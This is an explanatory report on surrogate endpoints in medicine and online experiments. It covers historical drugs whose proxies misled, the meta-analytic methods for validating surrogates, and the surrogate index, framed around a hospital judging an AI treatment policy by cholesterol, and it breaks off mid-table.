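| Milrinone, for heart failure | Better cardiac output and exercise tolerance | 29% died, against 23% on placebo |
| Flosequinan, for heart failure | Better exercise tolerance | Risk of death 1.43 times as high |
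| Immediate zidovudine, for HIV without symptoms | Slower loss of CD4 cells | 95 deaths, against 76 with deferred treatment |
| Fluorouracil with leucovorin, for advanced colorectal cancer | Tumours shrank in 23% of patients, against 11% on fluorouracil alone | Almost no difference |

The FDA approved flosequinan for patients whom other drugs didn't help enough, on condition that a trial measure its effect on mortality. When that trial showed more deaths, the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Unlike the other proxies in the table, exercise tolerance matters to patients for its own sake. Some might accept a higher risk of death to be able to climb the stairs, but they would need to know about the risk first.

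The hospital's own proxy, cholesterol, had a poor record when Fleming and DeMets were writing. They cite an analysis of 50 randomised trials of drugs, diets and hormones that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, as expected, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. These averages cover very different treatments, some of which may have helped while others did harm. A newer drug, simvastatin, had recently lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30% in a trial. A hospital that knew only how far each treatment lowered cholesterol could not have predicted which ones would save lives.

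Fleming and DeMets give several reasons why a surrogate may fail. It may not lie on the causal pathway from the disease to the outcome. The disease may harm patients through several pathways, while the treatment affects only one. In most cases, they think the most plausible explanation is that the treatment has unintended effects unrelated to the disease process. They admit that they are speculating, because even in hindsight nobody fully understands how most of these treatments acted.

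### Fluoride and bone density

After menopause, women lose bone, and those with thinner bones have more fractures. Sodium fluoride stimulates bone formation, so doctors expected it to reduce fractures. Doctors prescribed it widely even though the FDA had not approved it for this purpose, so the proxy misled them rather than the regulator.

In *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues review their four-year trial in 202 women with osteoporosis. All the women received calcium, and half also received fluoride while the rest received a placebo. Bone density in the lower spine rose by 35% on fluoride, but the women on fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24 on placebo, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

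Riggs and colleagues concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle. A density scan doesn't measure brittleness, so the proxy didn't capture this harm. The result also depended on which bone was scanned. The spine became denser, but the shaft of the radius, a bone in the forearm, lost 4% of its density. A doctor who scanned only the spine would have seen a large gain and missed this loss.

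About a third of the women did not complete the trial, which weakens its evidence, but later research supports the main result. *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) combined the available trials and found that fluoride increased bone density in the spine without reducing vertebral fractures. Higher doses led to more fractures outside the spine.

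### Rosiglitazone and an inconclusive outcome trial

Rosiglitazone is a drug for type 2 diabetes. Doctors hoped that lowering blood sugar would also protect patients from the complications of diabetes, including heart disease. The FDA approved the drug in 1999 and the European regulator approved it in 2000. Both approvals came after short trials in which the drug improved blood glucose and glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, 2022).

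In several early trials, the rosiglitazone group had more cardiovascular events, and in 2000 the European regulator asked for a long-term study, later called RECORD. In 2007, before RECORD finished, Nissen and Wolski combined the results of 42 trials. *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs, reports that they found the odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on rosiglitazone (95% interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds of cardiovascular death were 1.64 times as high, but the interval (0.98 to 2.74) included 1, which means no difference. A second analysis that year, of four trials with 14,291 people, found a similar increase in heart attacks and twice the risk of heart failure, but no increase in cardiovascular deaths.

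RECORD followed 4,447 patients and did not confirm the increase in heart attacks. Patients who added rosiglitazone to a standard diabetes drug had about as many cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions overall as patients who took two standard drugs. More of the rosiglitazone patients had heart failure (1.7% against 0.8% in an interim analysis). The review *Glucocentric Drugs in Cardiovascular Disease Protection and Heart Failure* points out that patients and doctors knew who was receiving rosiglitazone, and that the trial recorded too few events to be conclusive.

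In 2010, European regulators took rosiglitazone off the market, while the FDA kept it on sale under strong restrictions. At the FDA's request, researchers at Duke University then re-examined the RECORD data. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that they confirmed the original findings. *Peroxisome proliferator-activated receptor agonists modulate neuropathic pain* notes that the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in November 2013.

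The evidence that good results on a surrogate hid lethal harm is weaker for rosiglitazone than for encainide and flecainide, though people often cite it as an example. The trials support the more limited conclusions that lowering blood sugar did not protect patients from cardiovascular disease as hoped, and that the drug caused more heart failure. The heart failure is probably another harm that the drug caused independently of the proxy, since it is hard to see how lower blood sugar would cause it. The dispute over whether the drug caused heart attacks lasted for years because the only large outcome trial began after approval and was too small to settle it. The FDA responded by requiring cardiovascular outcome trials for diabetes drugs.

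### Aducanumab and amyloid

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that amyloid drives the disease and that removing it would slow patients' decline. The developer, Biogen, ran two large trials that measured patients' memory and daily functioning, but stopped both in March 2019 after an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. Amyloid fell in both trials, but when Biogen analysed the complete data, only one trial showed a benefit, with 22% less decline on the high dose than on placebo.

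The FDA's outside advisers voted against accepting the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug works. In June 2021, the agency nevertheless granted accelerated approval, a provisional route for drugs that affect a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. It cited the reduction in amyloid as the basis and required Biogen to run another trial. The European regulator's committee recommended against approval. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug and ending the required trial, so it will probably never be clear whether the drug works.

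In the other cases, regulators used a proxy because outcome data did not yet exist. For aducanumab, the FDA had conflicting results from two outcome trials and relied on the proxy anyway. The negative trial doesn't prove that the paradox occurred, and nobody has shown that the drug speeds up the disease. But amyloid levels could not explain why the trial results differed. They also did not measure safety. Scans showed brain swelling or small bleeds in about four in ten patients on the high dose.

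Amyloid may be more informative for other drugs. In 2023, the FDA granted accelerated approval to another antibody, lecanemab, because it reduced amyloid. The agency granted full approval after a confirmatory trial supplied clinical data, as Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. Lecanemab's success doesn't show that aducanumab worked, because antibodies that clear the same protein can differ in how much they clear, how quickly, and what else they do.

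### Torcetrapib, stopped before approval

Torcetrapib, a drug that no regulator approved, raised HDL ("good") cholesterol and lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol. People with higher HDL and lower LDL have less cardiovascular disease, so the drug seemed promising on both proxies. Its developer tested it in ILLUMINATE, a trial that randomised 15,067 people with cardiovascular disease or diabetes to atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, with or without torcetrapib.

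The investigators planned about four and a half years of follow-up but ended the trial early. Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* that cardiovascular events were 25% more common with torcetrapib and deaths 58% more common (95% interval 14% to 139%). Systolic blood pressure was also 5.4 mmHg higher. Other drugs that act on the same target don't seem to share these harms, which suggests that torcetrapib had additional effects. HDL may also have been a poor proxy. Ayupova and colleagues note that raising it has not consistently reduced cardiovascular events in trials, as one would expect if HDL and heart disease have a common cause.

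The drug harmed the trial's participants but not the general public, because the developer measured events and deaths before selling it. An agency that accepted the two cholesterol results as sufficient would have considered the drug a clear success.

Brody and colleagues asked whether blood tests on a few hundred people could have given an earlier warning about torcetrapib. They started with 200 proteins whose levels had changed after three months on the drug, and excluded those that the change in cholesterol could explain. For 95 of the rest, they used genetic data to estimate how such a change would affect health. Changes in four proteins predicted higher blood pressure, which the trial had found, but changes in two others predicted lower blood pressure. Changes in two more predicted an increase in diabetes that the trial had not observed. Measuring many proteins may help reveal side effects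 that a single proxy misses, but the researchers knew the trial's result before they began, and the method has yet to predict one in advance.

### A useful treatment that the proxy would have missed

Relying on a proxy can also lead people to reject a good treatment. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder, immune cells swallow bacteria but can't kill them because they don't produce the necessary burst of superoxide. Children with the disease have repeated, often life-threatening infections. Researchers hoped that interferon gamma would restore the cells' ability to produce superoxide and kill bacteria.

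Fleming and DeMets describe how the researchers first planned a trial so short that it could measure only superoxide and bacterial killing. Before it began, they redesigned it to count serious infections as well. Interferon gamma reduced the rate of these infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on superoxide or bacterial killing. The FDA approved it for the disease in 1990. Had the researchers run the original, shorter trial, they would have concluded that an effective drug didn't work.

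The hospital could make this mistake with the AI. Suppose half of the patients reach the cholesterol target under either policy, but the AI's treatment plans prevent blood clots and raise survival from 75% to 79%. A trial that measured only cholesterol would find no difference between the policies, and the hospital might reject the better one. This error may be especially likely with a more capable AI if it finds ways to help patients that the people who chose the proxy had not considered.

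### How often and how far surrogates mislead

Fleming and DeMets chose their cases because the surrogates had failed, so their list can't show how often surrogates fail. They write that such failures are not isolated. Ciani, Buyse and colleagues say in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes* (2013) that potentially complete failures remain relatively rare.

Fleming and DeMets report one fuller tally, from 16 major AIDS trials. The treatment delayed AIDS or death in eight of them, and the CD4 count improved significantly in seven of those eight. It also improved significantly in six of the eight trials in which the treatment had no such benefit. So the treatment delayed AIDS or death in seven (54%) of the 13 trials in which the CD4 count improved significantly, hardly more than the 50% among all 16.

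Ciani and colleagues compared 84 randomised trials whose primary outcome was a surrogate with 101 whose primary outcome mattered directly to patients. Six leading medical journals had published the trials in 2005 and 2006. The surrogate trials were more likely to favour the treatment (62% against 37%). Among trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the average odds ratio was 0.51 for surrogates and 0.76 for patient-relevant outcomes, where a lower number means a larger benefit. After adjustment for differences between the trials, the effects were 46% larger in the surrogate trials (95% interval 5% to 104%).

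Ciani, Manyara and colleagues later cited this as evidence that surrogate trials overestimate health benefits by more than 40%. That goes further than the comparison allows, because the two groups of trials tested different treatments and measured different things. Surrogates are usually closer to the treatment's immediate action, so we would expect a larger effect on them even if they were perfectly valid. In the example where the AI affects survival only through cholesterol, the odds ratio is 0.43 for missing the target and 0.70 for dying. By the same calculation, the effect on this perfect surrogate is 64% larger than the effect on survival.

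Some of the difference may also come from how researchers ran the trials. The surrogate trials were about half as large, with a median of 371 participants against 741, and more of them took place at a single centre, where trials tend to report larger effects. When Ciani, Buyse and colleagues also adjusted for single-centre trials, the difference fell to 28%, with an interval from −4% to 72%. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that a large effect on a surrogate means an equally large benefit to patients.

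In *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, Wallach, Ciani and colleagues (2018) examined drugs that the FDA had approved on surrogates between 2005 and 2012. They compared the trials behind each approval with later trials of the same drug that measured the same surrogate. For most of the drugs, they found no later trial similar enough to compare. For yes-or-no surrogates, the effects were 50% larger in the original trials, but this estimate rests on only 12 pairs of trials and its interval runs from 1% to 123%. For continuous surrogates, the 31 pairs showed no average difference. These comparisons address a separate problem, that the effect on the surrogate itself may shrink when someone repeats the trial.

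A regulator could allow for exaggeration by discounting every effect on a surrogate by, say, a third. That would make weak drugs harder to approve, but it would not have stopped encainide or torcetrapib, because discounting an expected benefit never turns it into an expected harm. To learn when a surrogate reliably predicts whether a treatment helps or harms, researchers need trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome. Ciani, Buyse and colleagues point out that studies of this kind have each covered a single treatment or class of treatments in one disease.

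## How is a surrogate validated across many trials?

A single trial gives only one data point on whether effects on the surrogate predict effects on the true outcome. With ten or twenty trials that measured both, researchers can plot one dot per trial and see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. If the dots lie close to a line, researchers can measure only the surrogate in a later trial and use the line to predict the effect on the outcome.

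Daniels and Hughes developed a method of this kind in 1997 to study whether HIV drugs that raised CD4 counts also delayed AIDS or death. In 2000, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues published one that uses individual patients' records. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020) explain in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* that researchers turned to many trials because single trials had too little statistical power to verify Prentice's capture condition. Each trial is now one data point, so doubling the number of patients in a trial makes its data point more precise but does not add another.

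Randomisation makes each trial's estimates of the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome unbiased, so these effects won't be correlated just because frail patients tend to have both bad cholesterol and poor survival. However, nobody assigns trials at random to have large or small effects on the surrogate, so other differences between trials could still create a correlation. For instance, trials of stronger drugs may also have enrolled younger patients. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, accept that a close relationship between the effects doesn't prove that the surrogate lies on the causal path to the outcome, but they still consider it useful for prediction.

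### How the calculation works

Researchers begin inside each trial. Let *Z*ᵢⱼ be 1 if patient *j* in trial *i* receives the new treatment and 0 if not. For measures on a continuous scale,

*S*ᵢⱼ = *m*ᵢ + *α*ᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

*T*ᵢⱼ = *n*ᵢ + *β*ᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢⱼ

Here *α*ᵢ is the treatment effect on the surrogate in trial *i*, *β*ᵢ is the effect on the true outcome, and *m*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ are the control group's averages. *e*ᵢⱼ and *u*ᵢⱼ are each patient's deviations from their own group's averages.

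The next stage relates the two effects across trials:

*β*ᵢ = *λ*₀ + *λ*₁*α*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ

The slope *λ*₁ is the extra effect on the outcome for each additional unit of effect on the surrogate. The intercept *λ*₀ should be close to zero, because a treatment that has no effect on a good surrogate should have no effect on the outcome. The last term, *d*ᵢ, is the part of the effect on the outcome that the line doesn't predict, such as deaths from side effects. Its standard deviation across trials is *ψ*.

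Each trial supplies only estimates of *α*ᵢ and *β*ᵢ, and chance errors in them can distort the line. Errors in the surrogate effects flatten it. If a fifth of the variation in those estimates is independent noise, a true slope of 0.6 will look like 0.48. Errors can also suggest a relationship where none exists, because the same patients supply both estimates. Suppose twenty trials test the same drug in similar patients, so that the true effects are identical every time. By chance, the treatment group will contain healthier people in some trials and sicker people in others, and healthier people do better on both measures. The dots will then tend to slope upwards even though the true effects don't vary.

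Daniels and Hughes allowed for this by treating both estimates as uncertain and including the correlation between their errors. Simple meta-regression treats the effect on the surrogate as if it were known exactly. *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) compared several methods on trials in multiple sclerosis and gastric cancer. The methods predicted the average effect almost equally well, but those that included more of the uncertainty could give wider prediction intervals. Simple meta-regression may therefore predict the average effect well but give a prediction interval that is too narrow.

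The fuller method has practical problems. Trial reports rarely give the correlation between the errors, so researchers must calculate it from patients' records, which they often can't get. According to Sofeu and Rondeau, a common version of the method for survival data often fails to converge on an answer when researchers adjust for estimation error.

Researchers can test the line by hiding one trial's effect on the true outcome, fitting the line to the other trials, and predicting the hidden effect. They repeat this for every trial and count how often the prediction interval contains the observed effect.

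### Why a surrogate can work for patients and fail for trials

R-squared (*R*²) is the share of variation in one quantity that another accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The individual-level *R*² is the squared correlation between *e*ᵢⱼ and *u*ᵢⱼ. The trial-level *R*² is the share of the variation in *β*ᵢ that the line accounts for:

*R*²(trial) = 1 − *ψ*² / Var(*β*ᵢ)

The first can be high while the second is close to zero. Suppose four trials each compare a new cancer drug with the same standard treatment, using "alive and cancer-free after three years" as a surrogate for survival to five years. On the standard treatment, 50% of patients are cancer-free after three years. Of these, 95% survive to five years, compared with 5% of the rest, so overall survival is 50%. On the new drugs, 5% of the patients who are not cancer-free survive as well, and the other results are:

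| New drug | Cancer-free after three years | Five-year survival of cancer-free patients | Five-year survival of all patients | Effect on survival (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 95% | 51.8% | +1.8 |
| B | 54% | 95% | 53.6% | +3.6 |
| C | 56% | 85% | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| D | 58% | 88% | 53.1% | +3.1 |

The individual-level *R*² is between 0.7 and 0.8 in every trial, so a doctor who knows whether a patient is cancer-free can predict survival well. But drugs C and D also damage the heart and kill some cancer-free patients. The trial-level *R*² is practically zero, so knowing how many more patients a drug makes cancer-free doesn't help predict how many lives it saves.

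Pathological complete response in breast cancer is a similar case. It means that a pathologist finds no invasive cancer in the tissue removed at surgery after drug treatment. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of later recurrence, progression or death of those without one. But the trial-level *R*² was only 0.03. Some researchers argued that the trials were too few and too different, and that the strong association among patients was enough to justify the surrogate. Buyse and colleagues reply that an association among patients isn't enough, whatever faults the analysis has.

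Side effects and common causes can both explain such a gap, but Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason may be that doctors act on the surrogate. If a patient's tumour has not disappeared by the time of surgery, the doctor may prescribe more aggressive treatment afterwards. The group with fewer complete responses then receives more of this treatment, and its survival may catch up. This can remove the relationship across trials between effects on the surrogate and effects on survival, even if the original treatment would otherwise affect survival only through the surrogate.

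A high trial-level *R*² is limited because it describes groups rather than individual patients. Bone density can help show whether a drug prevents fractures, but *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (2026) points out that a patient whose density has risen may still break a hip.

### The surrogate threshold effect

A doctor or regulator can't tell from an *R*² of 0.7 alone how large an effect on the surrogate must be before they can expect any benefit. Burzykowski and Buyse named this minimum the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true outcome with stated confidence, usually 95%.

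Suppose the surrogate is the time until a cancer progresses, and the outcome is the time until death. The effect on each is a hazard ratio, the rate at which patients on the new treatment have the event divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. Researchers work with its natural logarithm, which is zero when the treatment has no effect. Suppose that past trials give

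log HR(death) = 0.6 × log HR(progression)

with a prediction error (standard deviation) of 0.08. The upper end of the 95% prediction interval must be below zero for a benefit:

0.6 × log HR(progression) + 1.96 × 0.08 < 0

log HR(progression) < −0.261

HR(progression) < 0.77

A trial with a progression hazard ratio of 0.85 would miss the threshold, because the predicted hazard ratio for death would be 0.91 with an interval from 0.78 to 1.06, which includes harm. A trial with a progression hazard ratio of 0.65 would meet it, with a predicted hazard ratio for death of 0.77 and an interval from 0.66 to 0.90. If the prediction error were 0.16 instead of 0.08, the threshold would fall to 0.59, and few cancer drugs delay progression that much.

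This calculation treats the new trial's effect on progression as exact. Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) note in *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change As Surrogate* that the threshold does not account for the new trial's size. If the trial measures log HR(progression) with a standard error of 0.10, this contributes a standard error of 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 to the predicted effect on deaths. The combined error is √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10, and the threshold becomes 0.72.

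A stricter rule requires the whole confidence interval for the effect on the surrogate to lie beyond the threshold. *Disease-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival in adjuvant trials*, an analysis of 20 pancreatic cancer trials, uses this rule with a threshold hazard ratio of 0.96. In the invented example, the observed progression hazard ratio would have to be below about 0.63 for the upper end of its interval to be below 0.77.

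### What real validations have found

Colon cancer was an early success for surrogate validation. Sargent, Wieand and colleagues (2005), in *Disease free survival versus overall survival as a primary end point*, pooled the records of 20,898 patients from 18 trials. They tested whether disease-free survival at three years, meaning survival without the cancer returning, could replace overall survival at five. According to Saad and Buyse (2020), in *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*, this work established the surrogate for stage III cancer, which has spread to nearby lymph nodes. The evidence is weaker for stage II cancer, which hasn't spread to the lymph nodes.

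Some later results are in this table:

| Surrogate and true outcome | Trials | Trial-level *R*² (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival for overall survival, early HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) | Buyse and colleagues |
| Progression-free survival for overall survival, advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) | Buyse and colleagues |
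| The same, more recent analysis | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) | Buyse and colleagues |
| Complete response for event-free survival, breast cancer | 12 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) | Buyse and colleagues |

In HER2-positive breast cancer, 20% of patients have relapsed or died after about 6 years, and 20% have died after about 13 years. A valid surrogate could therefore roughly halve the length of a trial.

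The high values in cancer are partly due to how researchers define the surrogates. Disease-free and progression-free survival both count deaths, so part of each surrogate is the outcome itself. *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy* tested two surrogates for overall survival in prostate cancer. Recurrence-free survival, which includes deaths, had a trial-level *R*² of 0.56. The *R*² was 0.16 for the time until a blood test indicates that the cancer has returned, a measure that does not count deaths from other causes as events.

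Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, analysed 18 trials that compared blood-pressure drugs with placebo or no treatment. They describe blood pressure as the closest thing to a gold standard among surrogates, yet *R*² was only 0.41 for systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) and 0.64 for diastolic pressure. A drug had to lower systolic pressure by 7.1 mmHg more than the control, or diastolic pressure by 2.4 mmHg more, before the researchers could predict fewer strokes with 95% confidence. They could not find a threshold for deaths from all causes. A hospital could therefore use blood pressure to predict whether a drug prevents strokes, but these trials don't support using it to predict survival.

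*The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD* (Vilaca, Schini and colleagues, 2024) examined bone density as a surrogate for fractures, using records from 22 placebo-controlled trials of osteoporosis drugs. Fourteen trials had the data to relate the change in hip density after two years to spine fractures. *R*² was 0.73 (interval 0.33 to 0.84), and density had to rise by 1.43 percentage points more than on placebo to predict fewer fractures. For hip fractures, *R*² was 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65) and the threshold was 3.07 points. *R*² was lower when density was measured after one year, at 0.59 for the spine and 0.27 for the hip, though the intervals overlap with those for two years.

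On 19 December 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified the two-year change in hip bone density as a validated surrogate for late-stage trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis at risk of fracture. Companies can use it instead of counting fractures, which takes two to five years. The project behind the application began in 2013, and the Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis* (2025) notes that the project took more than a decade even though the necessary trials already existed.

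### How strong does the relationship have to be?

Health technology assessment agencies, which advise health systems on whether to pay for treatments, disagree about when to accept a surrogate as valid. In its 2011 report on cancer surrogates, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) accepts a surrogate if the lower end of the 95% interval for the trial-level correlation is at least 0.85, which corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.72. It rejects the surrogate if the upper end is at most 0.7, an *R*² of 0.49. Otherwise, IQWiG considers the surrogate's validity unclear, but companies can still use the surrogate threshold effect to argue for a benefit.

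A technical guide for England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) says instead that a cut-off may be unnecessary and that analysts should focus on the predicted effect and its uncertainty.

With a fixed standard, companies know in advance what they have to show, and there is less room for negotiation once the results are in. But *R*² depends on how much the past treatments differed, as well as on how well the surrogate predicts. In the example with a slope of 0.6 and an error of 0.08, suppose the effects on log HR(progression) have a standard deviation of 0.3 across trials. The explained variance is then (0.6 × 0.3)² = 0.0324 and the unexplained variance is 0.08² = 0.0064, so *R*² is 0.84. If the past drugs were more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the explained variance would be 0.0036 and *R*² would be 0.36. The surrogate would look excellent in the first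 set of trials and poor in the second, even though the slope and the scatter around the line are the same.

The cut-offs also vary between researchers. Vilaca and colleagues cite 0.65 as an appropriate target for *R*². *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a study of lung cancer, rates values above 0.5 as good, above 0.75 as very good and above 0.9 as excellent. Only one result in the cancer table would pass IQWiG's rule, the earlier colorectal estimate of 0.98, which fell to 0.46 in the larger analysis. The breast cancer result of 0.85 would narrowly fail because the lower end of its interval is 0.67.

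Predictions are more useful to an agency deciding on a price, since it needs to know how much longer patients are likely to live. But someone must still decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Sofeu and Rondeau also point out that unless *R*² is exactly 1, some uncertainty about the effect on the outcome remains however many patients the new trial enrols. A trial that measures the outcome directly can reduce its uncertainty as far as its budget allows.

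In 2026, a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, published recommendations on these questions. The report, by Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, distinguishes three levels of evidence, here with LDL cholesterol as the example:

- Level 3 is biological plausibility, such as a known role for LDL in clogging arteries.
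- Level 2 is an association between LDL and death among individual patients.
- Level 1 is an association across randomised trials between the effect on LDL and the effect on deaths, which researchers have examined in trials of statins.

The task force treats biological plausibility as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a fall in the amount of virus in the blood is a plausible surrogate in several infectious diseases, but good data showing no relationship with the final outcome would outweigh that plausibility. For level 1, the task force wants patients' records from many relevant trials, and methods that allow for errors in both effects and the correlation between them. It recommends that economic models carry the uncertainty through to the estimate of cost-effectiveness. It also suggests calculating how weak the relationship could be before a treatment stopped being worth its price.

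By these standards, simple weighted regression is suitable only for rough exploration, but Vilaca and colleagues used it in their published work on bone density. This may matter less for bone density than for surrogates that are noisier or measured in smaller trials, because large trials measure the average change in bone density precisely.

Companies seldom meet the recommended standard. About 60% of the FDA's new drug approvals over the past two decades relied on surrogates, but the task force found few appraisals whose economic models included level 1 evidence. Manufacturers often say they lack the data. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis relating effects on the marker to effects on patients' outcomes. Of the other 15, only three showed consistently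 strong associations.

### Where a validation stops applying

Even a successful validation usually rests on few data points. The interval for bone density and spinal fractures, 0.33 to 0.84, is compatible with either a rather weak surrogate or a very good one, despite records from more than 70,000 people. *Recurrence-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival after neoadjuvant chemotherapy*, a study of oesophageal cancer, used hospitals instead of trials as its units. It estimated an *R*² of 100%, with a lower bound of 40%. Its threshold hazard ratio was 0.70, so a treatment would still have to cut the rate of recurrence or death by about 30% before one could predict a survival benefit.

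The trials are also a selected group. A treatment gets a dot only if it was tested in a trial large and long enough to measure the true outcome, and if researchers have access to the results. None of the 22 bone-density trials tested sodium fluoride, which made the spine denser without preventing fractures there. The high *R*² therefore comes from a collection that lacks the best-known counterexample, though this doesn't refute the FDA's decision, which concerns density at the hip.

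A surrogate can become less predictive as medicine changes. Progression-free survival predicted overall survival well in colorectal cancer when patients had few options after their first treatment failed. Once better treatments became available, patients whose cancer progressed early could still live a long time, which probably explains why *R*² fell from 0.98 to 0.46. *Proxy Praxis* still gives this surrogate as an example of a highly predictive one.

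The same may be happening in melanoma. According to *New Perspectives and Open Issues in the Adjuvant and Neoadjuvant Treatment* (2026), an influential analysis validated recurrence-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in trials of interferon and immune checkpoint inhibitors. Anti-PD-1 antibodies, a newer class of drugs, have since clearly reduced recurrence when given after surgery, but trials have not yet shown a survival benefit. Because these drugs can also produce lasting remissions after the cancer has spread, some patients in the control group may do just as well by taking them later. Longer follow-up may still show a survival benefit, but the older trials couldn't have shown how large it would be.

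Applying a validation from one type of drug to another is harder still. NICE and other agencies advise against it, though companies sometimes do it when they lack better data. In one appraisal, the economic model for nivolumab, an anti-PD-1 antibody, used a relationship estimated from trials of interferon. The ISPOR task force suggests asking experts how much such a relationship might differ for the new drug and adding that uncertainty to the prediction.

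Another option is a hierarchical model, in which each class of drugs has its own line but the lines are assumed to be similar. The estimate for a class with few trials then also uses data from the other classes. The model needs trials from at least three classes, preferably more, and its estimate for a new class depends heavily on the assumption that the class resembles the old ones.

Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density*, tested whether the bone-density relationship depends on how a drug works. Most osteoporosis drugs slow the breakdown of bone, while some newer ones build it. For spinal fractures, *R*² was 0.73 with all the drugs and 0.78 with only those that slow breakdown, and the thresholds were nearly identical. Vilaca and colleagues conclude that density predicts fractures whatever the mechanism. But only two of the 14 trials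 in that comparison tested other kinds of drug, so removing them could hardly have changed the result. The analysis using density after one year included five such trials, and the result for romosozumab, which raised density far more than the others, fell within the predicted range. That is some evidence that the relationship extends to drugs that build bone, but it is little evidence about a drug whose mechanism none of the trials tested, and even less about a treatment plan that an AI has put together in a new way.

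## How well do short tests predict long-term results in software and AI products?

Validating a surrogate in medicine typically uses ten or twenty trials. A large online company can run that many A/B tests in a day, each giving two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing what they do. According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years, such as how many people still use the product. So they also need proxies, and by leaving some tests running, they can check those proxies far more often than medicine can.

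### Combining short-term measures into an index

A surrogate index is a prediction of the long-term outcome that combines several short-term measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, designed it for cases where no single dataset contains everything. Suppose a school authority randomly assigns pupils to small or large classes and wants to know the effect on graduation, which is years away. The experiment has produced reading and maths scores but no graduation results. Older records contain scores and graduation results for other pupils, but no information about class size. The calculation has three steps:

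1. Use the older records to fit a formula that predicts graduation from the scores.
2. Apply the formula to every pupil in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for large classes from the average for small ones.

If small classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, and the formula adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of graduating for each maths point and 0.6 for each reading point, the estimated effect on the graduation rate is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8 percentage points. The weights for maths and reading are estimated from the older records, so nobody has to choose them by judgement.

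In general, the index for someone with short-term results *s* and background characteristics *x* is the average outcome of such people in the older records, E[*T* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]. The difference in the average index between the two arms equals the effect on the true outcome under three assumptions:

- **Fair assignment.** The treatment is random, or as good as random among people with the same background.
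- **Surrogacy.** The short-term measures together satisfy Prentice's capture condition.
- **Comparability.** People with the same background and short-term results have the same long-term outcomes in both datasets.

Earlier work on surrogates implicitly assumed comparability. The two datasets can't be used to test whether the assumptions hold, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

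Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that has learned from informative adverts that clicks often lead to purchases. If it then runs a clickbait advert, clicks rise but purchases don't, so an index based only on clicks would wrongly predict extra sales. Adding the time people spend on the website should reduce this error, since people misled by the advert are likely to leave quickly.

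### A test on nine years of employment data

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues for Independence, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial had followed people for 36 quarters (nine years). They treated the 5,445 participants in Riverside as the experiment and hid their later results. For the older records, they used data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and hid who had been in the programme. In Riverside, the programme had raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The table compares two ways of estimating that figure early.

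| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
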